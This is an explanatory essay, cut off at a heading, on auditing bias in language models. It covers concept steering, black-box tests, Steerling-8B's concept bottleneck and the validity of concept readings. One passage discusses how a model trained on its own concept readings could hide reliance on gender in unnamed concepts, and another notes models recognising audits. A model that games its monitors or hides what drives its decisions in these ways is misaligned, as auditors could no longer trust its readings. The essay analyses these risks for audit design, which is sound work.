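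The admissions task asks whether a competitive university should accept a student, given a first name, grades, clubs and recommendation letters. The medical task measures the model's accuracy on exam questions whose right answer does not depend on the patient's gender or ethnicity. Most models showed group differences below one point on both tasks, and steering usually gave similarly low figures. Low figures matter here because a method that found bias everywhere would be useless to an auditor. The models were not simply ignoring the admissions profiles, since grades alone accounted for 41% to 63% of the variation in predictions. The appendix includes one notable exception, in which Qwen2.5-7B accepted Black applicants 3.18 points more often than white ones when the profile stated the applicant's race outright. The difference was only 0.24 points with first names and at most 0.88 with steering.

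### Checks on the internal figures

If steering exposes a real risk, some ordinary text should produce a similar effect. Cyberey and colleagues replaced the gender line in the loan profiles with first names from US birth records. Across the models, readings along the gender direction correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of girls among the babies given each name. When they compared only the names at the two extremes, Llama's black-box result went from −0.69 to −4.26, close to the internal result of −5.11. The finance model's black-box result changed sign, which brought it into agreement with the steering result.

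This is the strongest evidence in the audit, because loan applications do contain names. But the agreement weakens when the comparison widens to include names that are more than 90% female or male. Llama's figure shrinks to −1.26, and Qwen's effect is slightly larger for this wider set than for the most gendered names. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) points out that names also convey race and social class, so part of the −4.26 could come from something other than gender.

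Another check replaces the direction with a second one, built from texts that people wrote once as themselves and once as someone of another race, with the writers' gender recorded. On the credit task, the slopes for the two directions always had the same sign but not always a similar size. For the finance model, the slopes are −3.66 and −2.15, even though the directions are almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 would mean identical). A likely reason is that the auditor scales each direction on a different set of texts.

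The third check asks whether steering disturbs the rest of the profile. Cyberey and colleagues use the first-order Sobol' index, which is the share of the variation in predictions that a single input accounts for:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

Credit history has an index of 0.33 for Llama when the profile mentions neither gender nor name. The index is 0.34 under steering and 0.37 when the profile includes names. Across the five most influential inputs of each model, steering shifted no index by more than 0.01, while stating gender shifted indices by up to 0.02 and adding names by up to 0.07. In admissions, however, steering lowered the index for grades in Ministral-8B from 0.63 to 0.58 or 0.59.

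Small shifts in these indices are only partly reassuring. If a step towards "woman" also lowered every applicant's debt estimate by the same amount, all the predictions would fall together and each input's share of the variation would stay the same. The check can therefore show that steering does not greatly change the inputs' relative influence, but it cannot detect a direction that shifts debt by a fixed amount along with gender. The index also assumes that the inputs are independent, which Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge is not quite true of entries such as age and housing.

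### Fair outputs in a mortgage audit

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, ran a similar comparison on mortgages. They gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically white. The model approved 27.13% and 27.27% respectively, and only 22 pairs received different decisions. They then calculated the average difference between the two groups' hidden states and added multiples of it to 32 approved applications with white names. Adding 40 times the difference in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into denials. Shifting applications with Black names in the opposite direction had little effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, decisions on applications with Black names were easier to flip.

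In the layers that Tripathy and Buckmann examined, the average difference was about 1% of the size of a hidden state, so an edit 40 times as large is about 40% of that size, far more than the difference a name makes. Their result shows that decisions can respond to this direction, but it provides little evidence of how often names change decisions in practice. As a control, they repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group and flipped far fewer decisions. But those directions were also much shorter, so the same multiplier produced a smaller edit. Random directions of equal length would be a better control.

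Two of their observations apply to the credit audit. First, a single slope can easily hide an effect that works in only one direction, which is another reason to plot the individual points. Second, when they steered Llama-3.1-8B, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below 0.5 in the layers that mattered. A score that divides by this combined probability still looks normal when that happens. If "Bad" had a probability of 2% and "Good" 3%, the score would be 40%, although the model would almost certainly have written something else. Cyberey and colleagues steer much more gently, which lowers the risk, but it still makes sense to report the combined probability.

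*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also reports that changing only a person's demographic details altered how strongly a model's hidden states matched a representation of expertise, even in settings where tests of behaviour found no difference.

### Stated race and implied race

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) introduced the court task in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They gave models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 statements by defendants without mentioning race. The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standardised English. For death sentences, the figures were 27.7% and 22.8%.

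Cyberey and colleagues found no such gap between dialects in most of the newer models. To check how far this result depended on the cue, they also stated the defendant's race in words such as "A black man". The table shows the change in conviction rates in percentage points, where positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants.

| Model | Dialect | Stated race | Internal, direction from dialect texts | Internal, direction from identity texts |
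|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | +3.21 | +2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | +6.61 | +6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | +2.25 | +1.75 |
| Saul-7B | +2.91 | −14.70 | +19.66 | +4.62 |

Every model convicts less often when told that the defendant is Black, two of them by more than 14 points, but more often when steered towards "Black". Cyberey and colleagues cite the internal results as evidence that their method is more robust, because the two directions always agree in sign on this task. On admissions, Llama's two race directions had opposite signs (−0.15 and +0.25), though both values were close to zero. Two directions built by the same procedure can also agree and still both miss what happens when a prompt mentions race.

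Part of the disagreement is measurement error. Only the sign of Saul-7B's slope is reliable, because its size falls from 19.66 to 4.62 when the direction comes from other texts. The two directions come from different layers and have different scales, and a bank or court with a tolerance of five points would reach opposite conclusions depending on which one it used.

The opposite signs are harder to attribute to error, and independent evidence shows that models respond differently to stated and implied race. When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". Given text in African American English, the same models produced only negative ones, such as "lazy". The study also found that GPT-3.5, whose training included human feedback, had much more favourable stated associations than GPT-3, but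 that its associations with the dialect had hardly changed. Such training could easily make a model more lenient when a prompt contains the words "a black man" while leaving in place a harsher association that those words do not trigger.

Tonneau and colleagues help explain why dialect has so little effect. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, signalling the user's race through a name, dialect, earlier conversation or an outright statement. When asked to infer the user's race, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Black" for 99.4% of prompts that stated the user was Black, but for only 14.5% of prompts in African American English. A dialect test may therefore only occasionally change the race this model infers. Steering changes the model's association with race every time, and the race direction reflects that association rather than the text's label. Cyberey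 and colleagues noticed that the models often assigned a sentence to a different group from the one in the dataset, which they say probably explains why the two black-box tests conflict.

That explanation works less well for stated race. If Llama almost always registers a stated race, the words "a black man" should push its internal reading strongly towards "Black". If a higher reading also means more convictions, stating race should raise the conviction rate, but the rate falls by 14.44 points. The words may also trigger a second, stronger response that the race direction does not capture, such as caution learned in training. Alternatively, the direction may carry something besides race, such as informal speech. Tonneau and colleagues found that dialect can affect answers without any inference about race. OLMo-2 never identified the writers of African American English as Black, yet dialect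 changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. The direction from identity texts is some evidence against this second explanation, though people who write as someone of another race may also imitate a way of speaking.

An auditor could test these explanations by steering the model on prompts that state race. If the association raises convictions and stating race separately makes the model more lenient, cancelling the race reading in a prompt about "a black man" should lower the conviction rate further. If cancelling it changes nothing, the direction probably does not measure what the words convey.

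### What an auditor could report

Until someone settles this, a single figure for "racial bias" would be misleading. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue, along with the range of results. In eight of their nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues for race gave clearly opposite results. An audit that used only one cue would have differed from the majority of cues on the direction of the bias in 32.4% of cases.

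For Saul-7B, the report could state that African American English raised convictions by 2.9 points, that stating the defendant was Black lowered them by 14.7, and that steering raised them by between 4.6 and 19.7 points per unit. Which figure matters most depends on the text the model will be given. If a court gave it transcripts that didn't state anyone's race, the dialect figure would best approximate the effect on defendants. The steering result would then be a reason to look for other cues that might have a larger effect, rather than a forecast of extra convictions. Such a search was useful in the credit audit, where Llama's internal slope suggested a gender effect that had hardly appeared when the applicant's gender was stated, and tests with strongly gendered names then revealed it.

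A near-zero black-box result also needs careful interpretation. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable effect, although the test detected disparities that they had planted. However, the models nearly always recognised an undisguised audit, and being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference did. Steering does not prevent this recognition, because the model still receives the same test prompt.

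Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their method. They assume that a concept lies along a single straight direction, but other researchers have found features that no single direction can represent. The scale also depends on the validation texts, so its neutral point can be misplaced when a task differs from them. Earlier, in 2025, when Cyberey and colleagues applied a gender direction to a new task in a small Qwen model, most of the readings fell on the feminine side, and they had to recentre them on examples from that task. A misplaced neutral point affects the slope if predictions follow a curve, but not if they follow a straight line. The slope also does not show which phrases in a profile drive the effect.

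Finally, the directions treat gender as a scale from masculine to feminine and race as one from white to Black, which Cyberey and colleagues call a gross oversimplification. People outside those categories do not appear in the results. Varying one direction at a time can also hide combined effects of gender and race, such as a model penalising Black women but favouring white women.

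## Can a model be built so that each prediction divides into concepts?

An auditor who steers a finished model has to construct the concept direction, and the result can depend heavily on how they construct it, as it did for Saul-7B in the court audit. With a concept bottleneck, the developer builds the concepts into the model, so every auditor works with the same directions and can read each concept's contribution to each prediction from the model's own arithmetic.

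### From classifiers to language models

The classifiers that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 compute their answers only from concept scores. A bank's concepts might include steady income, heavy debt and past defaults. If the answer is a weighted sum of the scores, each concept contributes its score times its weight. Training tries to reduce two penalties for error, called losses. One compares the concept scores with concept labels, and the other compares the final answer with the correct one.

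Concept labels are expensive when people have to write them. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train text classifiers without human-written concept labels. Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class in a dataset, which produced between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset. They then scored how similar each text was to each concept, using a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers. They trained a layer on top of RoBERTa, a small language model, to reproduce these scores. A final layer predicts the class as a weighted sum of the scores. Its training pushes most weights to zero so that a person can read the result.

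These classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary ones. In sorting Yelp reviews into positive and negative, accuracy was 98.1%, compared with 97.8% for RoBERTa trained in the usual way. Accuracy was only 93.1% without one correction step, but that step changes what the scores mean. Before training the concept layer, Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero whenever the concept came from the list for a class other than the text's own. Suppose "slow service" is on the list for negative reviews, and a customer writes that the service was slow but the food was wonderful. The review is positive, so the target for "slow service" is zero even though the review mentions it. The layer learns from such targets, so its concept scores become partly predictions of the class.

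Sun and colleagues also built a version that generates text, including a chatbot that detects toxic requests. A bottleneck is harder to use for generation because a model that can write about anything needs far more than a few hundred concepts, plus an unnamed channel for information the concepts don't cover.

### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Steerling-8B is a general-purpose language model that applies this idea. It has 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Guide Labs, which built the model, announced it in *Steerling-8B* (2026) as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts humans can understand, and to training data. The technical report by Madsen and colleagues describes how it works.

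Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model that writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts fully masked, and the model fills in one position at a time, beginning with the one it is most confident about. It computes a hidden state and logits for every masked position, as other language models do for the next token, so the arithmetic below applies to both kinds of model.

The concept module sits between the last hidden state *h* and the logits. One small network gives each of 33,732 named concepts a reading between 0 and 1. Another does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, three times as many. Every concept also has a learned direction, written *K*ᵢ for a named concept and *U*ⱼ for an unnamed one. The module multiplies each direction by its reading and adds up the results:

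$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}.$$

The residual *ε* is whatever the concepts leave over. Because the model computes each logit by multiplying its input by a list of weights, the logit for token *y* splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

If the concept "debt" has a reading of 0.8, and its direction would add 1.5 to the logit for "Bad" at full strength, it contributes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to that logit. The final model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones at each position, so the auditor has at most 160 contributions to read for each logit, plus the residual.

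The named concepts come from an automated system called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million passages with about 500 million short phrases, which Madsen and colleagues grouped and merged into the final list of concepts. The list covers subject matter, tone and demographic terms. A smaller model then labelled the roughly 11 billion passages in the training text. Unnamed concepts get no label before training, but some are recognisable afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling and another for the word "you" in six languages.

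### Training the concept parts

The formula alone does not ensure that the concept parts contain anything sensible, so Madsen and colleagues use four losses in training. The language modelling loss trains the model to fill in masked tokens correctly.

The concept loss compares the readings of named concepts with the Atlas labels. A label says only that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, so the loss combines the readings at the passage's masked positions into a probability that the concept appears at least once:

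$$P_c = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

Readings of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three positions give a combined value of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The model can match a positive label by detecting the concept at any one position.

The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed part to match what is left of *h* after subtracting the named part specified by the labels, which shrinks the residual. Finally, the independence loss penalises the named and unnamed parts for varying together from token to token, so that they don't store the same information, but it detects only linear relationships between them.

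Early in training the readings are unreliable. If the model had to predict words from them, the language modelling loss could also train them to carry information beyond what is in their labels. Madsen and colleagues counter both problems with teacher forcing, which gives the output layer the correct concept values instead of the model's own. For named concepts, the probability of this substitution starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 during pretraining, the main phase of training. The unnamed part has no labels, so they substitute what remains of *h* after subtracting the correct named part.

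They tested lower settings on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Another language model rated how well the words each concept promotes matched its label. The average rating stalled near 2.6 out of 5 when the probability for named concepts fell to zero, but reached about 3.7 when it was held at 0.5. Because nobody supplies correct labels when the finished model is in use, they lowered the probability to zero during mid-training, a shorter phase after pretraining, so that the model learned to work from its own readings.

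### Why an exact sum proves little

The split is exact, with no approximation at all. That sounds like strong evidence, but the residual is by definition whatever is left over, so the parts would add up to the logit for any choice of concepts. Take a hidden state *h* = (3, 1) and token weights (1, 1), which give a logit of 4:

| Concept part | Residual | Contributions to the logit |
|---|---|---|
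| (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| (−1, 2) | (4, −1) | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| (0, 4) | (3, −3) | 4 + 0 = 4 |

The top row might come from a carefully trained concept. The other two rows are arbitrary, but their sums are equally exact, and in the bottom row the meaningless part accounts for the whole logit.

Edits at this point in the model don't help to tell the rows apart, because deleting any part of a weighted sum lowers the total by that part's contribution. If the auditor deletes the concept part (2, 0) and leaves the residual unchanged, the logit falls by 2. Deleting (−1, 2) lowers it by 1, which also matches that part's contribution.

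Madsen and colleagues also point out that the three parts always add up to *h*. In ordinary use, the output layer therefore receives the same hidden state as it would without the concept module. If an auditor scrambled all the concept readings and let the model recalculate the residual, the output would not change. The readings affect the prediction only when something fixes or removes part of the residual. During training, dropout removes parts of the residual at random, so the model predicts badly unless the concept parts carry useful information.

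Even without a residual, the split would not be unique. The hidden state has 4,096 entries, but there are 33,732 named directions, so many different combinations of concepts can add up to the same state. The combination the auditor sees depends on how training has shaped the readings.

### Five conditions for an interpretable model

Madsen and colleagues define an inherently interpretable model by five conditions. The table compares them with what the design of Steerling-8B secures.

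| Condition | What it requires | What the design secures |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts are part of the computation that produces the output | Yes, for edits that hold the residual fixed |
| Agreement | The contributions predict the effect of an edit within a stated tolerance | Exact at the last step only |
| Validity | Edits lead to states that training has prepared the model for | Yes for masked words, less clearly for concepts |
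| Interpretation | Each label accurately describes its concept | No guarantee; depends on the labels and the concept loss |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the residual is reported | No guarantee; someone has to measure it |

Agreement at the last step covers only a concept's direct effect, not its influence through earlier layers. Madsen and colleagues steer the model by adding a concept's direction in earlier layers, where the formula does not predict the result exactly.

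Removing words from the prompt is the most valid intervention, because the model processed masked words throughout its training. It was not trained on added concepts during pretraining, and Madsen and colleagues describe adding them at that stage as an out-of-distribution change. They later included four short training phases in which the model learned to respond to added concepts.

In a small study of interpretation, people rated a sample of the labels favourably, but the study did not check every concept. The definition also leaves open how much coverage is required. A bank could reasonably demand more for credit ratings than a publisher would for suggested headlines.

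### How much the concepts cover

Let *N*, *M* and *R* be the amounts that the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual add to a logit. Madsen and colleagues measure coverage on text that the model did not see in training, as the average of

$$\frac{|N| + |M|}{|N| + |M| + |R|}.$$

The result was 0.876 after mid-training and 0.893 after a further phase that taught the model to follow instructions. Each figure combines named and unnamed concepts, and Madsen and colleagues don't report the two separately, so the named share could be 80% or 10%. Training pushes the unnamed part to reproduce whatever the named part misses, so total coverage could be high even if the named concepts contributed almost nothing. Guide Labs has released the model's weights, and the two terms are separate in the formula, so an auditor could calculate the split. For the bank, the named share on its own loan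 profiles would be much more useful than the published average.

Because coverage is calculated from absolute values, it can be high even when the residual is large relative to the logit. If the named concepts contribute +5, the unnamed ones −4 and the residual +1, coverage is 90%, but the logit is 2 and the residual equals half of it. A decision also depends on the difference between two logits. Suppose the concepts add 8 to both "Good" and "Bad", while the residual adds 1 to "Bad" and nothing to "Good". Coverage is then 100% for "Good" and 89% for "Bad", but the residual alone determines the rating. An auditor should therefore divide the difference between the logits into contributions and measure how much of it the named concepts explain.

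Developers can also raise coverage by changing the design. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a version with no residual, so its coverage was 1 by construction. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model scored about 31% without the residual and 36% with it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage. Guessing would score 25%. They kept the residual and acknowledged that perfect coverage in this experiment did not indicate a better decomposition.

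The residual remains after mid-training, although Madsen and colleagues constrained it further by raising its dropout rate from 10% to 30% and adding a loss that discourages it from varying with the named part. Other choices lowered coverage. For example, compressing the unnamed directions to about a fifteenth of their size reduced coverage from roughly 0.90 to 0.80 in the small model, a drop they accepted because the saving was so large.

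Removing the residual from the finished model is a more direct test of how much the model needs it. Guide Labs did this and found only a small effect on several benchmark tasks, which is good evidence that the named and unnamed parts together contain most of what those tasks require. Removing the unnamed part as well would show how well the model performs with the named concepts alone.

### Detection and interventions

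Guide Labs also tested how well the named readings detect concepts in new text. Given one passage that contains a concept and one that does not, the passage with the concept gets the higher reading 96.2% of the time (an AUC of 0.962). The AUC is much more informative than the model's concept loss of 0.002, which is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. If a typical passage contained ten of them, a detector that always gave every concept the same low probability would have a loss of about 0.003.

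An auditor still has to interpret the detection result carefully. If that result is based on labels from the Atlas system, as the training was, it measures agreement with another model's judgement. The probing experiments also showed that a model can represent a concept accurately without using it.

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, attach small concept layers at several depths of an existing model. Their method learns the concepts without labels and names them afterwards. To test whether the model relies on its concepts, they delete the concept dimensions that most support a prediction and compare the effect with deleting the same number at random. When a Qwen model had to supply a missing verb, deleting the most supportive concepts had a much stronger effect than deleting random ones, although a matching model without concepts was better at the task.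 Ranjbar and colleagues caution that the test does not show that each dimension is a clean concept.

An auditor would learn even less from the test about Steerling-8B, because its logit is a plain sum, and deleting the largest positive contributions is bound to lower the sum more than deleting random ones. In a better test, the auditor would choose a concept by its label before looking at the contributions. For example, the bank's auditor could raise the debts stated in a profile and check whether the logit for "Bad" changes by about as much as the contribution labelled "debt". If the logit rises and that contribution doesn't, the model is handling debt under another label, in the unnamed part or in the residual.

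### Costs and scaling

Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, ahead of Llama 2 7B (48.2%) but behind Llama 3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the comparison models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The gap is wider for the versions trained to follow instructions. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 33.6%, Llama 3 8B 55.4% and OLMo 2 7B 51.7%. All the comparison models are well behind the current leaders.

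These figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the concepts, because the models also differ in training data and methods. Steerling-8B was weak early on partly because Madsen and colleagues had masked too much of the text late in pretraining and included too little mathematics and code. Mid-training corrected this and raised the score on arithmetic word problems from 14% to 44%.

A cleaner comparison comes from smaller models that Madsen and colleagues trained on the same data with and without the concept module. They fitted curves of the form

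$$\text{loss} \propto (\text{compute})^{\alpha},$$

where a more negative *α* means that the loss falls faster as computing power grows. Adding concepts changed *α* from −0.060 to −0.070 in next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in diffusion models. They interpret this as a small, fixed offset and conclude that the cost of interpretability does not grow with scale. Ismail and colleagues had called it a fixed tax in 2025.

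With different exponents, the gap between the two kinds of model changes with computing power, and here it narrows as computing power grows. Madsen and colleagues think this is partly because the concept list is the same size for every model. The concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters when the rest of the model has 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B, so the smallest models have a disadvantage that shrinks as model size increases. The computing budgets for the small concept models span only a factor of about 30, and Steerling-8B used nearly 250 times as much computing power as the largest of them. The fitted curve still predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 against a measured 2.72. This supports the claim that the design scales predictably, but it doesn't show how good an equally large model without concepts would have been.

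Madsen and colleagues report that interpretability improves with scale. In their small models, more computing power went with better concept detection, higher coverage, less overlap between the named and unnamed parts, and concept directions that matched their labels better. The fits are modest. Computing power alone accounts for 49% to 75% of the variation in these measures, and a formula that treats model size and amount of training text separately accounts for 62% to 94%.

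The two formulas also disagree about Steerling-8B. Its measured overlap of 1.55 was better than the 2.16 predicted from computing power alone, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by the more detailed formula. For coverage, the formulas predicted 0.915 and 0.844, respectively, and the measured value was 0.876. In the earlier and smaller comparison by Ismail and colleagues, concept detection stayed flat as models grew. There is reasonably good evidence that these measures do not collapse with scale, but weaker evidence that they steadily improve.

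### Late overlap between named and unnamed parts

The independence loss stayed low for about two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply to a peak of around 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two schedules coinciding, so that the model was given heavily masked text just as teacher forcing was supplying fewer correct concept values. None of their small trial runs had shown the problem.

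A revised loss lowered the figure from 1.91 to 1.55 in mid-training, but the figure rose to 2.86 after the model learned to follow instructions. Coverage was highest at that point, so an auditor who looked only at coverage would have thought the model had become easier to interpret. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may appear differently in conversations than in ordinary text, but they have not established the cause.

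The size of the rise is hard to judge because the loss measures how strongly the two parts vary together but also grows when the parts get larger. Doubling both parts would multiply the loss by 16 without making them any more correlated. A correlation would be easier to interpret because it does not depend on size. Until someone reports one, the bank should not treat a small contribution from "gender" as the model's whole use of gender, because unnamed concepts that vary with it may contribute more.

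### Does training the readings make them less trustworthy?

A short post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to training a model's concept readings to match labels. It calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to check it. The worry is that the model learns to produce readings that look right while its decisions depend on something else.

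Guide Labs' main answer is the architecture, in which concepts feed into the logits through a linear path, so the effect of each one is known exactly. Guide Labs argues that high coverage means an edit to the concepts changes what the model does "rather than nudging a side channel". This answers part of the objection, because a reading with a large contribution does affect the logit if the residual stays fixed.

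The objection still applies to readings with small contributions. The concept loss rewards the model for detecting gender whether or not the prediction uses it. A model could therefore detect gender accurately along a direction that barely affects "Good" or "Bad", while the unnamed part determines most of the prediction. Total coverage would still be high, but the contribution labelled "gender" would be close to zero. The published measurements cannot rule this out for any particular decision, which is another reason to calculate the named share separately.

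Training on the Atlas labels gives the model no obvious incentive to hide that it relied on gender, because the labels describe what a passage is about and do not penalise the model for showing that reliance. The incentive would change if a developer used the readings as a target for good behaviour, which is the kind of training that worries people most. Madsen and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, in which rewards depend on the concepts a model uses to decide. A credit model that lost reward whenever its "gender" contribution was high could stop using gender, or it could move the same information into an unnamed concept. Either change would lower the "gender" reading, so the auditor would need a test that does not depend on it, such as changing the applicant's gender in the text.

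## How can one check that a reading measures the concept it is named after?

A gender contribution close to zero is reassuring only if the variable labelled "gender" tracks gender. Someone attached that label to a direction, a feature or a bottleneck variable, and the label can be wrong even when every calculation is correct. An auditor can test the label much as psychologists test whether a questionnaire measures anxiety.

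### Reliability and validity

Psychologists can't observe anxiety directly, so they infer it from answers to questions. They call such a quantity a construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applies the idea to computer systems and argues that many unfair outcomes come from a mismatch between a construct and the way a system measures it. Gender inside a language model is also a construct, because the auditor sees only hidden states and must choose how to turn them into a number.

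An instrument is reliable if it gives similar results when the thing it measures has not changed. Running the model twice on the same profile is not much of a test, since the hidden states will be practically identical. A better test is to reword each profile while keeping its gender cues, and to compare how much readings vary between applicants with how much they vary between wordings:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{applicants}}}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{applicants}} + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{wordings}}}.$$

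If the true values have a variance of 0.20 and the random error has a variance of 0.05, reliability is 0.8. This random error makes bias look smaller than it is. If the logit for "Bad" truly rises by 1.0 per unit of gender, a line fitted to the noisy readings will have a slope of about 0.8.

A reliable reading is still invalid if it measures the wrong thing. Content validity means the instrument covers the whole concept. A gender direction built from "he" and "she" may respond to pronouns but not to first names, titles or a mention of maternity leave. The auditor can check this by taking readings on profiles that each contain only one type of cue.

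Convergent validity means that different ways of measuring the same concept agree. A probe, a direction and a panel of human readers should rank the same profiles in roughly the same order. The two race directions in the court audit failed such a test because they gave Saul-7B slopes of very different sizes.

Discriminant validity means that the reading does not track other concepts. This is harder to test than it looks, because many of those concepts really are correlated with gender. Suppose half the applicants are nurses, 90% of them women, and half are engineers, 90% of them men. The average readings might be:

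| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Engineer | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Changing either the applicant's gender or their job moves the reading by 0.4, so this instrument measures job as much as gender. It would still classify at least 90% of applicants correctly, because most are female nurses or male engineers. The auditor can discover the fault only by testing enough examples of all four combinations of gender and job.

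Predictive validity means that the reading predicts other things that depend on the concept. If the model continues a profile with a sentence about the applicant, "she" should be more likely than "he" when the gender reading is high. The credit rating is a bad choice for this test, because a gender reading can be valid without predicting the rating if the model treats men and women alike.

### Features that disappear when the wording changes

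Sparse autoencoder features can have convincing labels and still be unreliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied autoencoders for the small model GPT-2 that keep only the *k* highest-scoring features for each hidden state and set the rest to zero. They paraphrased texts and checked how often features active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase.

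Rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of hidden states, survived paraphrasing 64.5% of the time when *k* was 32 but 49.7% when *k* was 128. Features active on at least half of the hidden states nearly always survived. Raising *k* made the autoencoders better at rebuilding the hidden state, so a developer who looked only at rebuilding error would have chosen the setting with the least reliable rare features.

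The cutoff causes much of the problem. If the third and fourth highest scores are 1.02 and 1.01 and *k* is 3, a tiny change in wording can swap them, and the reading for one concept drops from 1.02 to zero. Huang and colleagues found that the active features closest to the cutoff disappeared in 94.1% of paraphrases, and those furthest from it in 0.6%. They then trained autoencoders to keep active features ranked above their closest competitors after paraphrasing, which raised the survival rate of rare features by 8.8 percentage points on new texts. An auditor who cannot retrain the autoencoder can at least record each feature's score before the cutoff is applied.

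A reading that disappears when the text is paraphrased is not always faulty. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a particular word need not survive when that word is replaced. Likewise, a paraphrase that changes "she" to "the applicant" may remove the only sign of gender, in which case the gender reading should fall.

### The label study for Steerling-8B

Labels written by a language model carry a further risk, because a fluent label can make an accidental grouping of texts look like a concept. Madsen and colleagues tested for this in a study of Steerling's concept library. For each concept they listed the words that are unusually common in passages tagged with it, ranked by

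$$\mathrm{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}.$$

If "escrow" makes up one word in 1,000 in passages about mortgages and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100.

In the first phase, nine people saw only the word lists for 100 concepts from across the library. They named each list and rated how clearly its words formed a single concept. In 303 responses, they rated the concept recognisable 55% of the time, borderline 27% of the time, and incoherent or noisy 17% of the time.

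In the second phase, eight people rated how well several names fitted the same word list, without knowing where the names came from. The machine-written labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants in the first phase averaged 3.50. Labels borrowed from similar concepts scored much lower, at 2.72 and 2.08, so the participants were not simply approving any plausible name. The machine-written labels' lead over the human names is less impressive because the language model had 50 to 100 descriptive tags per group to work from, while the people had only the word list.

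This phase covered 34 of the library's 33,732 concepts, or about one in a thousand. Only about 38 concepts in the library refer to demographic groups, so a sample of that size would probably include none of them. The bank therefore learns very little about "gender" from this phase.

The more basic limit is that the study did not involve Steerling. The word lists come from tagged passages, so the participants checked whether a label fits some words, not whether it fits the variable that the model computes. Madsen and colleagues check the fit to the variable with a separate alignment score. They multiply a concept's direction by the model's output weights to find the tokens that the concept promotes most, and another language model rates how well those tokens match the concept's label and description. Steerling's average is 3.77 out of 5. Training does not directly reward this match, so the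 score is better evidence than a measure the model was trained to improve.

A "gender" label on Steerling's reading depends on a chain of claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Who or what judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The label fits words typical of the tagged passages | People, for 34 concepts | 3.98 out of 5 |
| The tags used in training fit their passages | A language model, for 4.9 million pairs | 2.94 out of 5 |
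| The reading is higher on passages with the concept | Comparison with concept labels | AUC of 0.962 |
| The concept's direction promotes fitting words | A language model | 3.77 out of 5 |

The second row is the weakest. On the judge's scale, 3 means that a concept is moderately present, and the average training tag scored slightly below that. The AUC probably uses the same kind of tags, so it could be high even for a mediocre reading. None of the rows compares the model's reading with a person's judgement of the same text.

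A high alignment score also doesn't guarantee that a reading measures its concept in an audit of loan decisions. A direction that promotes "she", "her" and "woman" should score a 5, but the reading that multiplies it could still rise whenever an applicant works as a nurse. The bank's auditor should look up the score for "gender" and then test the reading on the four combinations of gender and job.

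### Readings from a network that has learned nothing

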